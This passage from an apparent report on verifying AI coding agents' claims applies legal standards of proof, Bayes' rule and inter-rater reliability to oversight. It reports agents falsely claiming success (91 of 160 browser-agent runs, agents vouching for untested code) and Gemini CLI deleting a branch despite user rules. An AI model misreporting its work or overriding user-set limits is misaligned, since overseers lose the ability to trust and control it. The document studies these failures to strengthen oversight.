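| The agent's test log from before its last edit | Low | Low |
| An independent re-run on the final commit | High | Low |
| A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | High | Medium |
| Four held-out tests, all passed | High | High |

For both claims, the agent's statement alone gets a low grade because agents so often report success when they have failed. The log records 240 passes, but the agent made one more edit afterwards, and the log would look the same whether or not that edit broke something. This fault is common. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, the records contradict six reports on newly built agents. In four of these, the building agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

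The overseer then has a build system fetch the final commit, restore the original 240 tests and run them. Using the commit also means the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's list of edits. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested never took effect, and a monitor that logged only the requests would have recorded them as made. All 240 tests pass in the build system's run. The source is independent, the version is right and the coverage is complete, so the first claim gets the top grade.

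The re-run doesn't make the second claim, that the bug is fixed, any more likely. The same 240 tests passed on the old code, which certainly crashed on empty files. If the tests are about as likely to pass with the crash as without it, the likelihood ratio is about 1. An overseer who gave the repair a 60% chance of working before the re-run should still give it about 60% afterwards.

The second claim needs a test that can distinguish the two situations. The agent supplies one that feeds the program an empty file. The overseer runs it on the old commit, where the program crashes with the error the user reported, and on the new commit, where the program reports a total of zero. This applies Chen's patched-version comparison to a repair instead of an attack. A negative control also helps. If the same procedure with an ordinary file succeeds on both commits, the failure on the old one did not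 come from something unrelated, such as a missing component on the test machine.

If the old version no longer runs, the overseer can break the new one on purpose, for instance by removing the fix, and check whether the test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing, and Barnes recommends it especially when one agent has written both the code and its tests. A test that still passes isn't necessarily flawed, because some deliberate changes don't affect what the program does.

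The grade is medium because the test covers only one of the four kinds of empty input, and the agent chose which one. The agent also wrote the test, but that matters little because the test reproduced the user's own error on the old code.

The held-out tests supply the missing evidence. Before the agent started, the user wrote one for each of the four kinds of empty input and hid them from the agent. If all four pass, the second claim also gets a high grade. But if the program still crashes on a file with only column headings, the crash contradicts the second claim, although the narrower claim that the program handles a completely empty file still has good support.

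The first claim would keep its high grade even then, because it was about the 240 original tests, and they did pass. *AgentSWE* has a similar rule, under which a held-out failure does not by itself count against a report about tests run during development. An overseer who marked "all tests pass" as false because the bug survived would penalize an accurate statement and learn less about which of the agent's claims to trust.

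### One score or several parts

If a grade added up points for source, directness and coverage, an overseer who saw only the total could not tell which problem to fix. Suppose each earns 0, 1 or 2 points. An independent run of every test on the wrong commit would score 2 for source, 0 for directness and 2 for coverage. The agent's own run of half the tests on the right commit might score 1, 2 and 1. Both total 4. The first is almost no evidence about the delivered code, but a quick re-run on the right commit would fix that. The second is fair evidence for part of the claim and needs more tests.

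AgentStripes has a version of this problem, which Naik and colleagues acknowledge. Their score multiplies a safeguard's rating, divided by three, by a credit for the evidence, which is 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that an assessor has found in the code, which earns 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues set the credits by their own judgment and have not calibrated them. They report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score, and write that "a bare stripe count is not a result".

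They also cap an agent at one stripe if any of its main safety capabilities falls below "adequate", however well it does elsewhere. In their trial, requirements like this determined the levels, and the weights in the score did not. The worst gap in the evidence can likewise limit the grade for an agent's claim, since an impeccable source should not make up for a test that never exercised the bug.

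Evidence can come from a source other than the agent and still be indirect, as a case in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) shows. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had written rules to stop it from deleting branches. The program listed 14 such rules as loaded and active, yet the agent then deleted a branch twice. The program's listing showed that the rules had loaded, not that anything enforced them. Yan graded the evidence in 30 incidents of this kind on four levels: the user's account alone, reproduction by someone else or by a controlled comparison, confirmation in the code, and confirmation by the people who maintain the product. Repeated copies of one account did not raise the grade.

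Software should probably fill in the source of each piece of evidence, because readers are bad at identifying it. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to label which evidence in agents' records rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. A program can usually determine who wrote each line from the file that contains it.

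Separate parts take longer to read than one word, and an overseer with fifty claims to get through will want the word. The two are compatible as long as they stay together. After the fourth step of the example, the entries would look like this:

| Claim | Source | Directness | Coverage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Overseer's build system | Delivered commit | 240 of 240 tests | High |
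| The crash on empty input is fixed | Agent's test, overseer's run | Delivered commit; the old commit crashed as reported | 1 of 4 kinds of empty input | Medium |

Someone whose files always contain either orders or nothing at all could see from the second row that the three missing kinds don't matter to them. Someone whose suppliers often send files with only column headings would see which test to run next.

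## How strong must the support be before an overseer accepts a claim?

In the worked example, the claim "the crash on empty input is fixed" got a medium grade based on the agent's own test. An overseer could reasonably accept that claim if the program counts lunch orders for an office, and refuse it if the program calculates how much to pay suppliers. The evidence is the same, but a mistake would do more harm in the second case. Courts handle this with two rules, the burden of proof and the standard of proof.

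### Who has to persuade, and how far

*The beyond a reasonable doubt standard of proof* explains that *burden of proof* means the duty to persuade, and *standard of proof* means the degree of persuasion the law requires. Judges need both because they have to reach a decision. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge can't answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). When the evidence is too weak to settle a case, the party with the burden loses.

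An overseer can put the burden of proof on the agent. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the overseer sends it back to the agent and doesn't have to call it false. This seems fair, since the agent made the claim and can usually produce the missing record more easily than anyone else. Overseers who accept every report unless something looks wrong have in effect taken on the burden themselves, probably without deciding to.

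American courts commonly use three standards of proof. Pardo, in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2026), describes the lowest, preponderance of the evidence, as the default in civil cases, where it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. The intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies to some weightier civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital. The highest, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, applies to criminal convictions. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), notes that a criminal court sometimes acquits a person of sexual assault and a civil court then holds the same person liable for it. The two results are consistent because the civil court, which can't send anyone to prison, requires less proof.

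The law does not officially assign numbers to these standards, but researchers have asked judges to. *Legal standards of proof form a six-tier calibrated hierarchy* (2026) summarizes a survey of 124 judges, whose average answers were 54.4% for preponderance, 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence and 90.1% for beyond a reasonable doubt. Individual judges differed, and *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports especially wide variation for some of the lower standards that govern police searches.

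### From costs to a threshold

A simple calculation links the standard to the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of refusing a true one. Accepting the claim costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and refusing it costs *pR*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as refusing a true one, the threshold for accepting a claim is a probability of 0.5, which is close to the preponderance standard. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) traces this approach to 1967 work by the legal scholar John Kaplan. Kaplan started from the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for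 one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Kaplan's version of the formula has a well-known gap: it counts only the two mistaken outcomes of a trial and leaves out the two correct ones. Jellema gives an example from another legal scholar, Erik Lillquist, who assigned a value of 0 to a true acquittal, 1 to a true conviction, −1 to a false acquittal and −10 to a false conviction. False convictions are still ten times as bad as false acquittals, but the threshold falls to 83%. With other reasonable values for the correct outcomes, it can be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

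Defining *A* and *R* as differences fixes this. *A* is how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to refuse it, and *R* is how much worse it is to refuse a true claim than to accept it. With Lillquist's values, *A* is 10 and *R* is 2, which gives 10/12, or 83%. The definition matters for software too, because a bug that an agent failed to fix is in the program whether or not the overseer believes the agent's report. The extra harm from believing the report is that people stop looking for the bug and start relying on the program. *R* likewise includes whatever users lose while a working fix waits in a queue.

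People may also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, which implies a threshold above 99%. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which implies a threshold of 12.5%. A programmer who wants to finish a task and a customer whose records might disappear could easily disagree as much, so the threshold depends on whose judgment the formula uses.

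Jellema's answer is to estimate the costs, calculate the threshold, and revise the costs if the threshold seems unreasonable. His first attempt, for an imaginary law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders, gave a threshold of about 10%. He rejected that because it would allow detention on the slightest suspicion, and revised the costs until he got 52%. This comes uncomfortably close to choosing the threshold first and the costs afterwards, but it does put the costs in writing, where other people can dispute them.

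### What a passed check adds

The threshold is only useful if the overseer has some idea of *p*. Suppose 70% of an agent's fixes for a certain kind of bug are real, and 98% of the real ones pass a certain check. Out of 1,000 fixes, 700 are real and 686 of those pass. The other 300 don't fix the bug, and the value of the check depends on how many of them also pass.

| Chance that a failed fix passes | Real fixes that pass | Failed fixes that pass | Probability that a fix that passed is real |
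|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 686 | 15 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 686 | 120 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 686 | 270 | 0.72 |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and divides the number of real fixes that pass by the number of all fixes that pass. In the bottom row, where the agent may have written a weak test, a pass raises the probability that the fix is real only from 0.70 to 0.72.

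With a threshold of 0.9, only a pass on the check in the top row justifies accepting the fix. The overseer needs a check that lets through no more than about 25% of failed fixes. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer would accept the fix before any check, so only a failure can change the decision. Even with the weakest check, a failure would lower the probability that the fix is real to 0.32. A weak check can therefore be worth running if it takes few resources, as long as nobody treats a pass as strong evidence.

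If only one in ten of an agent's fixes is real to begin with, and failed fixes pass 5% of the time, a fix that has passed has a 31% chance of being a failure. It is easy to leave out the starting figure and mistake this chance for 5%. Lawyers call the equivalent mistake about guilt the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, found that students made more errors in the prosecution's favour when they read the frequency of a matching characteristic as a conditional probability instead of a percentage. Counts out of 1,000, as in the table, make the starting figure harder to overlook.

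The starting figure is also the hardest to justify. It could be the success rate for all agents, for this model, or for this model's repairs to database code, and these rates may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists this "reference class problem" among the challenges to putting probabilities on legal proof. In the middle row of the table, a starting figure of 0.50 would give 0.71 after a pass, and a starting figure of 0.90 would give 0.96, so the overseer could reach opposite decisions about the same test result. The rate at which failed fixes pass is easier to estimate, because someone can run the check on versions of the program known to be broken.

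When the support for a claim falls short of the threshold, the overseer can run a further check instead of refusing the claim. In the middle row, if accepting a failed fix would waste nine hours and refusing a real one would waste one hour, then accepting the fix wastes 1.34 hours on average and refusing it wastes 0.85. A check that settled the question for certain would be worth running if it took less than 0.85 hours, or about 51 minutes.

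### Reports that always say "success"

Bayes' rule applies to the agent's report as well as to tests. In the extreme case where the agent reports success whatever happens, its report doesn't change the probability that its claim is true.

One developer came across false reports of success in a small experiment with a browser agent, which operates websites by clicking and typing. Two models attempted each of four simple tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a separate program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs, the agent failed but reported success. Five more runs hit the step limit before the agent finished, and the agent did not report failure in any run.

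In all 155 runs that ended with a report, the agent reported success, but it had succeeded in only 64 of them (41%). Because the agents always reported success, someone reading one of these reports would still have to put the chance of success at 41%. Success rates varied greatly by task. Both models always managed to log in to a website, but on a task with controls that changed as the agent worked, 39 of 40 reports were false.

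A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse at logging in. In a typical failure, it entered the password, saw a "Logout" link and correctly took this as a sign that it had logged in. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and reported that a "Login" link showed it had logged in. It failed this way in 34 of 89 runs over several sessions. The company that hosted the model has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment on the same service.

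The developer is careful not to overgeneralize these results, which come mainly from four tasks and two models. One person wrote and ran all the software, and nobody else has repeated the work. The developer also once claimed that the logging-out failure was common to browser agents, but retracted this after two new tasks failed to produce it. When the developer broke off the login session halfway through, one of the two models admitted the failure in 18 of 20 runs, apparently because the login page had visibly come back. Reports from Advani's customer-service agents, by contrast, carried some information. An overseer has to find out whether a given agent's reports are informative, and can only do so by checking a sample of them against something else.

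### Is a probability enough?

Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that proof means passing a probability threshold. Their best-known examples involve purely statistical evidence. In one that Ross describes, a bus injures a pedestrian and nobody knows which company owned it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. A Blue Bus vehicle more likely than not caused the accident, yet most people are reluctant to make the company pay. Pardo notes that people usually accept an eyewitness's testimony in such a case, even if they know the witness is no more likely to be right than the statistic.

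Advani's customer-service agents succeeded in 82% of runs, so an overseer who requires only a 0.5 probability of success could accept all of their work without reading it.

Sensitivity may be what is missing. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Someone who accepts a run because 82% of runs succeed would also have accepted it if it had failed, but a good test would probably have exposed the failure. Ross objects that sensitivity is too strict a requirement for a verdict, because a careful court can reasonably convict on evidence that turns out to be misleading, and a false belief can never be sensitive. The objection matters less to an overseer, who can treat sensitivity as a matter of degree. The less likely a failed fix is to pass the check, the more sensitive the overseer's belief is.

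Much of the discomfort about the bus company probably also comes from a sense that it is unfair to hold someone liable for what similar companies or people usually do. Judging an agent's work on averages neither wrongs nor favours the agent. For small, reversible tasks, accepting claims on the success rate alone may be sensible. But the overseer would then accept about 18 failures in every 100 runs without knowing which, and would not notice if the rate got worse. Occasional checks would at least keep the figure up to date.

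Pardo thinks the bus example is less of a puzzle than it looks, because courts don't apply probability thresholds. He and Ronald Allen defend an account called relative plausibility, in which the parties offer competing explanations of the evidence. Under the preponderance standard, the better explanation wins. Under the criminal standard, a plausible innocent explanation is enough for an acquittal even if the prosecution's is better. On this view, the bus example doesn't contain enough information to compare explanations. Pardo also warns of an "illusion of precision" in thinking that either the strength of the evidence or the standard has an exact value. Ross answers the related complaint that numerical cut-offs are arbitrary by pointing out that every standard has a cut-off somewhere, and a number only makes it visible.

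Both sides' ideas can help an overseer. The "deployed and healthy" report had two obvious explanations, that the new version was working or that the old one was still running. Listing them shows the overseer which record to check to tell them apart. For an unusual claim like this, rival explanations are probably more useful than an invented probability of 0.87.

Numbers become more trustworthy when the same kind of claim comes up hundreds of times, which is much more common with agents than in court. Suppose an overseer picks 200 medium-graded claims at random, checks them thoroughly and finds that 170 were true. A medium grade then corresponds to a probability of about 0.85, at least for that agent and that kind of work, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.9. Without such a count, the overseer has no basis for using a medium grade in the formula.

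### Several claims at once

If a report makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To be 95% sure that all ten are true, the overseer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each one.

American law applies the standard of proof to each element of a case separately. A plaintiff might have to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each is 60% likely and the two are independent, the plaintiff has proved both to the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) lists it among the difficulties that a general probabilistic model of legal proof has to solve.

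Relative plausibility is one way to avoid this problem. If jurors compare one complete account with another, they don't have to multiply the probabilities of the elements, and the defendant's account also has several parts that could be wrong. But this doesn't help an overseer whose release will fail if any one of ten claims is false, because the overseer needs to know the chance that all ten are true, even if the report is more plausible than the alternatives.

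Independence is the more doubtful assumption. The chance that all ten claims are true could be as high as 0.95 if one misunderstanding would make them all false together, but it would be 0.50 if no two could be false at once. Agents' errors seem to come in groups, since most of the reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim contained more than one. This may be partly because longer reports have more room for errors. Still, an overseer who finds one false claim has a reason to check the rest of the report more closely.

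The overseer also has to decide whether to apply the threshold to each claim or to a group of claims. Claims to have fixed ten unrelated bugs can be accepted separately. But if a release is safe only when ten claims are all true, the combined support for all ten has to meet the threshold.

### Stricter evidence for riskier changes

The formula gives every claim its own threshold, but few overseers will calculate *A* and *R* for each one. Lawyers have similarly argued about whether the standard of proof should vary with the case. Jellema reports that Lillquist would ask whether the ideal standard differs widely between cases, and whether people would often misapply a flexible standard. Wide differences favour a flexible standard, and frequent mistakes favour a fixed rule.

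The support required for an agent's claim should surely depend on the stakes, since the same agent may correct a spelling mistake and alter a payment system on the same day. But an overseer who can adjust the standard may do so for bad reasons. Conklin's *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting* describes jurors who raise the standard for defendants they feel sorry for and lower it for those they dislike. An overseer with a deadline could similarly lower it for a report that would let the team finish. Setting a few fixed levels of required support before the work starts is a reasonable compromise.

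Wang and Liu (2026) propose illustrative levels of this kind in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* but have not tested them. The table puts their minimum requirements in plainer terms.

| Kind of change | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Low-risk, local and easy to undo | A test that gives the same result every time, a record of the change's origin, and a command that repeats the check |
| Affects several parts of the program, or an interface that others rely on | Tests of the old behaviour and of the interface, and a run that others can reproduce |
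| Moves or converts stored data | A rule that the data must always obey, a trial on representative data, and a rehearsal of undoing the change |
| High-risk payments, permissions or simultaneous operations | Tests on many generated inputs or on simultaneous operations, and independent verification |
| High-impact security or legal compliance | Independent review, a check against policy, and explicit acceptance |
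| Very high risk, with a requirement precise enough for formal checking | A formal or executable constraint, and independent evidence |

The levels fit the formula well. With the figures from the Bayes example, an overseer with a threshold of 0.9 can use a check that passes a quarter of failed fixes. If accepting a failed fix would be 99 times as bad as refusing a real one, the threshold is 0.99, and the check can pass only about 2% of failed fixes. Another test of the usual sort is unlikely to be that strict, which is a reason to require a different kind of evidence at the higher levels.

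The size of an edit is a poor guide to its level. Wang and Liu describe a shop's order system that marks orders as "active" or "cancelled". An agent adds a third label, "expired", for orders that the system closes because the customer did not pay in time. The code change may be only one new value and a few conditions, but a payment may arrive just after the order expires, a refund may already be under way, and older programs may not recognise the new label.

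Wang and Liu also separate assessing the evidence from making the decision, much as GRADE does. A change is "eligible" when, among other conditions, its claims have enough evidence, and "accepted" when everyone with authority over the affected risks has agreed to it. A manager's willingness to take a chance can't make up for missing evidence. If separate people are responsible for orders and payments, both may have to accept the new label. This deals sensibly with disagreements about how harmful a mistake would be, because each person can apply a threshold suited to the harm they would have to answer for.

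The scheme's weak point is that it specifies kinds of evidence but gives little detail on how strong that evidence must be. "Independent verification" by a second agent would satisfy the fourth level on paper, even if that agent misread the specification in the same way as the first. Wang and Liu recognise this problem and add that using a different model does not guarantee independence. An overseer would still need to know how often the required check lets a failed change through.

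### Does the wording of a standard change decisions?

A threshold matters only if it changes people's decisions, and studies with mock jurors suggest that numbers do this better than words. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro's 1990 review, covers studies that compared ways of defining the three legal standards of proof. When the definition included a probability, fewer verdicts went to the plaintiff as the standard became stricter, as the law intends. Definitions in words alone did not have that effect. According to Jellema, Kagehiro found that instructions such as "very likely" and "extremely likely" produced essentially the same verdicts. Her explanation is that a number has a place on a scale with known ends, 0 and 100%.

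A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students read a transcript and decided whether the defendant had an intellectual disability. Both the standard of proof and whether its definition included a number significantly affected their decisions.

Expressing a standard of proof as a number does not guarantee that people will follow it. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, gave mock jurors a civil case in which both the evidence and the standard were clear and precise. Under Canadian civil law, the standard is that the defendant more likely than not caused the damage, which is roughly a chance of at least 51%. The jurors still made mistakes in assigning liability, and Lariviere concluded that they had set the standard aside.

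Effects of the same size may not appear in code review, because a mock juror considers one invented case with nothing at stake, while a programmer may review dozens of real changes in a week. The experiments are still a reason to distrust bare labels such as "medium" and "high", because verbal definitions of this kind failed to change verdicts. An overseer who has counted outcomes could print the count beside the label, for example "medium: 170 of 200 such claims were true", along with the threshold for that kind of change. A reviewer could then see that 85% falls short of a 90% threshold without having to decide what "medium" means.

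## Do different people give the same claim the same grade?

A label such as "medium: 170 of 200 such claims were true" is useful only if people mean the same thing by "medium". If whoever graded those 200 claims was stricter than the person grading the next one, the count doesn't apply to that claim. Researchers call consistency between graders inter-rater reliability, and measure it by having several people label the same items separately.

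### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label identically. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the extreme case of two graders who mark every submission "pass". They agree 100% of the time, but their agreement doesn't show that either could recognise a bad submission.

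Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if they assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, two raters judge 100 claims from each of two collections. The figures for the mostly sound collection follow an example in the handbook.

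| | Mostly sound claims | Evenly split claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "supported" | 85 | 45 |
| Only rater A says "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters say "not supported" | 5 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the mostly sound collection, each rater says "supported" for 90 of the 100 claims. By chance, both would say "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "not supported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the evenly split collection, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

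The raters could be equally careful in both cases. Suppose each rater mislabels 5% of claims, whether or not the claim has support, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of the claims in any collection, but kappa will depend on the share of claims that lack support.

| Claims that lack support | Kappa | "Not supported" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 95% |
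| 20% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 50% |

Ordinary coding reports are probably closest to the middle row, since about a fifth of the claims in Yang and colleagues' comparison were unfaithful. Tang and colleagues chose to report percent agreement instead of kappa because a very common label can lower kappa even when raters agree often. That choice is fair to the raters, but an overseer mostly wants to catch the unsupported claims. In the bottom row, half of each rater's warnings are false alarms, and the 90.5% agreement doesn't show this. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two figures by publishing the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate either one. Without those counts, nobody should compare kappas from collections with different mixes of claims.

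Evidence grades also have an order, and ordinary kappa ignores it. A disagreement between high and medium counts as much as one between high and low. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between the two raters' grades, and *D*ₑ is the average distance expected by chance. On a scale of high, medium and low, neighbouring grades are one step apart, and high and low are two steps apart. (Some versions square the distances.)

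Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 claims, giving 45 a high grade, 30 a medium and 25 a low, and they agree on 80. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 whichever grades they disagree on for the other 20. *D*ₑ is 0.87. If all 20 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, *D*ₒ is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 0.77. If all 20 are between high and low, *D*ₒ is 0.40 and weighted kappa is 0.54. An overseer would much prefer the raters with the higher weighted kappa, because a claim that one person grades high and another low may be accepted or refused depending on who reads it.

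### What medical raters agree on

In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to three systematic reviews from their research centre. The reviews covered bronchiolitis (a lung infection in young children), torn rotator cuffs in the shoulder, and pain relief for hip fractures. Two experienced reviewers graded each review separately, making 111 assessments in all. The decimals in the table are kappas. The researchers reported percent agreement instead where at least one reviewer had given every item the same label.

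| Judgment | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Reviewers agreed most about inconsistency, which they could judge using I², a statistic that measures how much the results of pooled studies vary. As a rough guide, they called results consistent if I² was below 20% and inconsistent if it was above 50%. They disagreed more often when nobody had pooled the studies and they had to compare the results by eye.

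Reviewers agreed least about imprecision. To decide whether a result is precise enough, a reviewer has to know how large an effect must be to matter to patients, and many outcomes had no accepted figure. Two reviewers with different figures in mind are grading different claims, as in the pneumonia example from Core GRADE.

Reviewers often disagreed about risk of bias when they had to combine several judgments into one. For example, they had scored cohort studies from 0 to 9 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale but had no rule for converting a range of scores into low, medium or high risk. The lowest grade on the overall scale was also unclear, since some reviewers thought "very low" should apply only when there was no evidence at all.

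The two reviewers agreed perfectly on indirectness in the hip and shoulder reviews, but they gave every item the same label, so the result doesn't show that they would have recognised an exception. Whether evidence is direct also depends on the question. Pain was a main outcome in the hip review, but in the shoulder review it was only a step towards how well the arm worked. Hartling and colleagues suggest settling this before grading starts.

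These results come from four raters at one centre, and a larger study was more encouraging. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Ten were students of health research methods and 15 were members of the GRADE Working Group.

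| Raters | Overall impression | With GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Working Group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

These figures are for the reliability of two raters and can't be compared directly with Hartling and colleagues' kappas, but the increase within each group is large. Both groups had completed two training exercises, so the study compares structured with unstructured judgment and can't show what training adds. The students did nearly as well as the Working Group members, which suggests people can learn to apply GRADE consistently without years of experience.

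Everyone used GRADE second, after already thinking about each outcome, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. GRADE's developers also had an interest in the result, and one of them, Guyatt, co-wrote the paper.

Adding raters also raised reliability, to between 0.74 and 0.84 with three or four people. Reliability did not improve when pairs discussed their ratings and submitted a joint one, so an overseer with two reviewers may do better to collect separate grades than to ask for a consensus.

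### When a set procedure is not enough

Cochrane's *RoB 2*, a tool for judging risk of bias in randomised trials, prescribes the steps in more detail than GRADE does. Reviewers answer set questions about each trial, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, still found low reliability when four raters used it on a random sample of trials. Many of the questions require judgment, so raters can give the algorithm different answers and get different ratings.

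More detailed guidance may help people agree. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues held a calibration exercise and wrote instructions for applying the tool to one review. With the instructions, reliability for the overall rating was 0.11 on the first five studies and 0.42 on the other eleven. The average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The study had no comparison group without instructions, so practice may explain part of both improvements.

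The exercise and instructions took about 40 hours, which is a lot for a review of 16 trials. An overseer whose agents make thousands of similar claims could spread those hours over far more work.

Reviewers often don't check whether they agree with each other. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) examined about 40 systematic reviews and found only two that had formally tested agreement with Cohen's kappa.

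### The same evidence and a different threshold

Two people can also agree about the evidence and disagree about whether it is enough. The surveyed judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90% on average, but individual judges differ. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal judge Jack Weinstein published a small survey of the judges in his court. The nine who put a number on that standard gave answers from 76% to 95%.

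These judges sat on the same court and applied the same law. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 76% implies that a false conviction is about three times as bad as a false acquittal, while a threshold of 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad.

Jurors have less experience with the phrase than judges do. The verbal definitions that Kagehiro reviewed did not make mock jurors any stricter. This is roughly what would happen if each juror applied their own threshold regardless of the instructions, but the studies don't establish that this was the reason.

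Suppose two overseers agree that a bug fix has an 85% chance of working, but may accept it only if they are sure "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it works. An overseer who takes that phrase to mean at least 76% would accept the fix, and one who takes it to mean at least 95% would send it back. Someone who compared only their decisions might conclude that they had read the evidence differently. Agreement on grades is therefore worth measuring separately from agreement on decisions.

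### Agreement on agents' claims

No published study appears to have measured how often people agree when they grade the evidence for the same claims by AI agents. The closest figures come from researchers who labelled agents' errors, which is a different task.

Yang and colleagues had two people independently sort claims into eleven subtypes of error, grouped into four categories. Treating each subtype as a yes-or-no question, they found an average kappa of 0.757, ranging from 0.655 to 0.934. This is good agreement, but the agents had already withdrawn or corrected all of these claims, so the coders were deciding what kind of mistake each one was, whereas an overseer first has to decide whether there is a mistake.

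The lower kappas may partly reflect how rare some subtypes were. Only three of the 339 claims credited information to the wrong source. If two coders had each assigned three claims to that subtype, with two in common, they would have agreed on 99.4% of the claims, but kappa would have been 0.66.

It would be more useful for an overseer to know how well people agree on which claims in ordinary reports are unfaithful. Yang and colleagues don't have that figure because their second researcher only checked the first one's labels. Checking catches slips, but the second researcher had seen the first one's answers and so wasn't judging independently.

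Tang and colleagues had two researchers independently label 100 records of clashes between developers and agents. The researchers gave exactly the same answer 78% of the time on average, but the rate varied by question.

| Question | Percent agreement |
|---|---|
| Was the problem resolved? | 92% |
| Who resolved it? | 85% |
| What went wrong? | 79% |
| What did the damage affect? | 76% |
| How severe was the damage? | 71% |
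| Why did it go wrong? | 65% |

The raters agreed most about what a reader could see in the conversation and least about causes, which they had to infer. This fits the medical results and suggests that overseers will agree more easily on whether an agent ran the tests than on whether X caused the crash.

Even the 71% agreement on severity may mean less than it seems. In the full collection, an AI judge put 90.5% of cases into a single severity category, for cases where the developer lost only effort and trust. Two people who each chose that category 90.5% of the time at random would agree on more than 80% of cases. The two researchers agreed less often than that, so they must have used the labels differently. Without counts of the labels each researcher chose, nobody can tell how much of the 71% is due to chance.

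Tang and colleagues also ran a check that was closer to a verdict, in which two experts read 200 records and decided whether each described a genuine clash. They disagreed on only six. Most of the records did describe a genuine clash, so the experts would often have agreed by chance. If each expert accepted about 93% of the records, the share they finally judged genuine, then kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.77.

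Advani reports a kappa of 0.86 for 200 failed customer-service conversations, but this measures agreement between human labels and a program that searches an agent's last message for phrases such as "all set". It shows that the program works, but not whether two people would agree. The test also left out conversations that the program had labelled ambiguous, which were 20.9% of all the failures, so the full set would probably have been harder for people to label.

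In the AgentStripes trial by Naik and colleagues, agreement between two panels of AI judges on the agents' levels had a kappa of 0.79 when both panels saw the same files. Kappa was 0.09, about what chance would produce, when the panels saw different selections of files. This result applies to human raters too.

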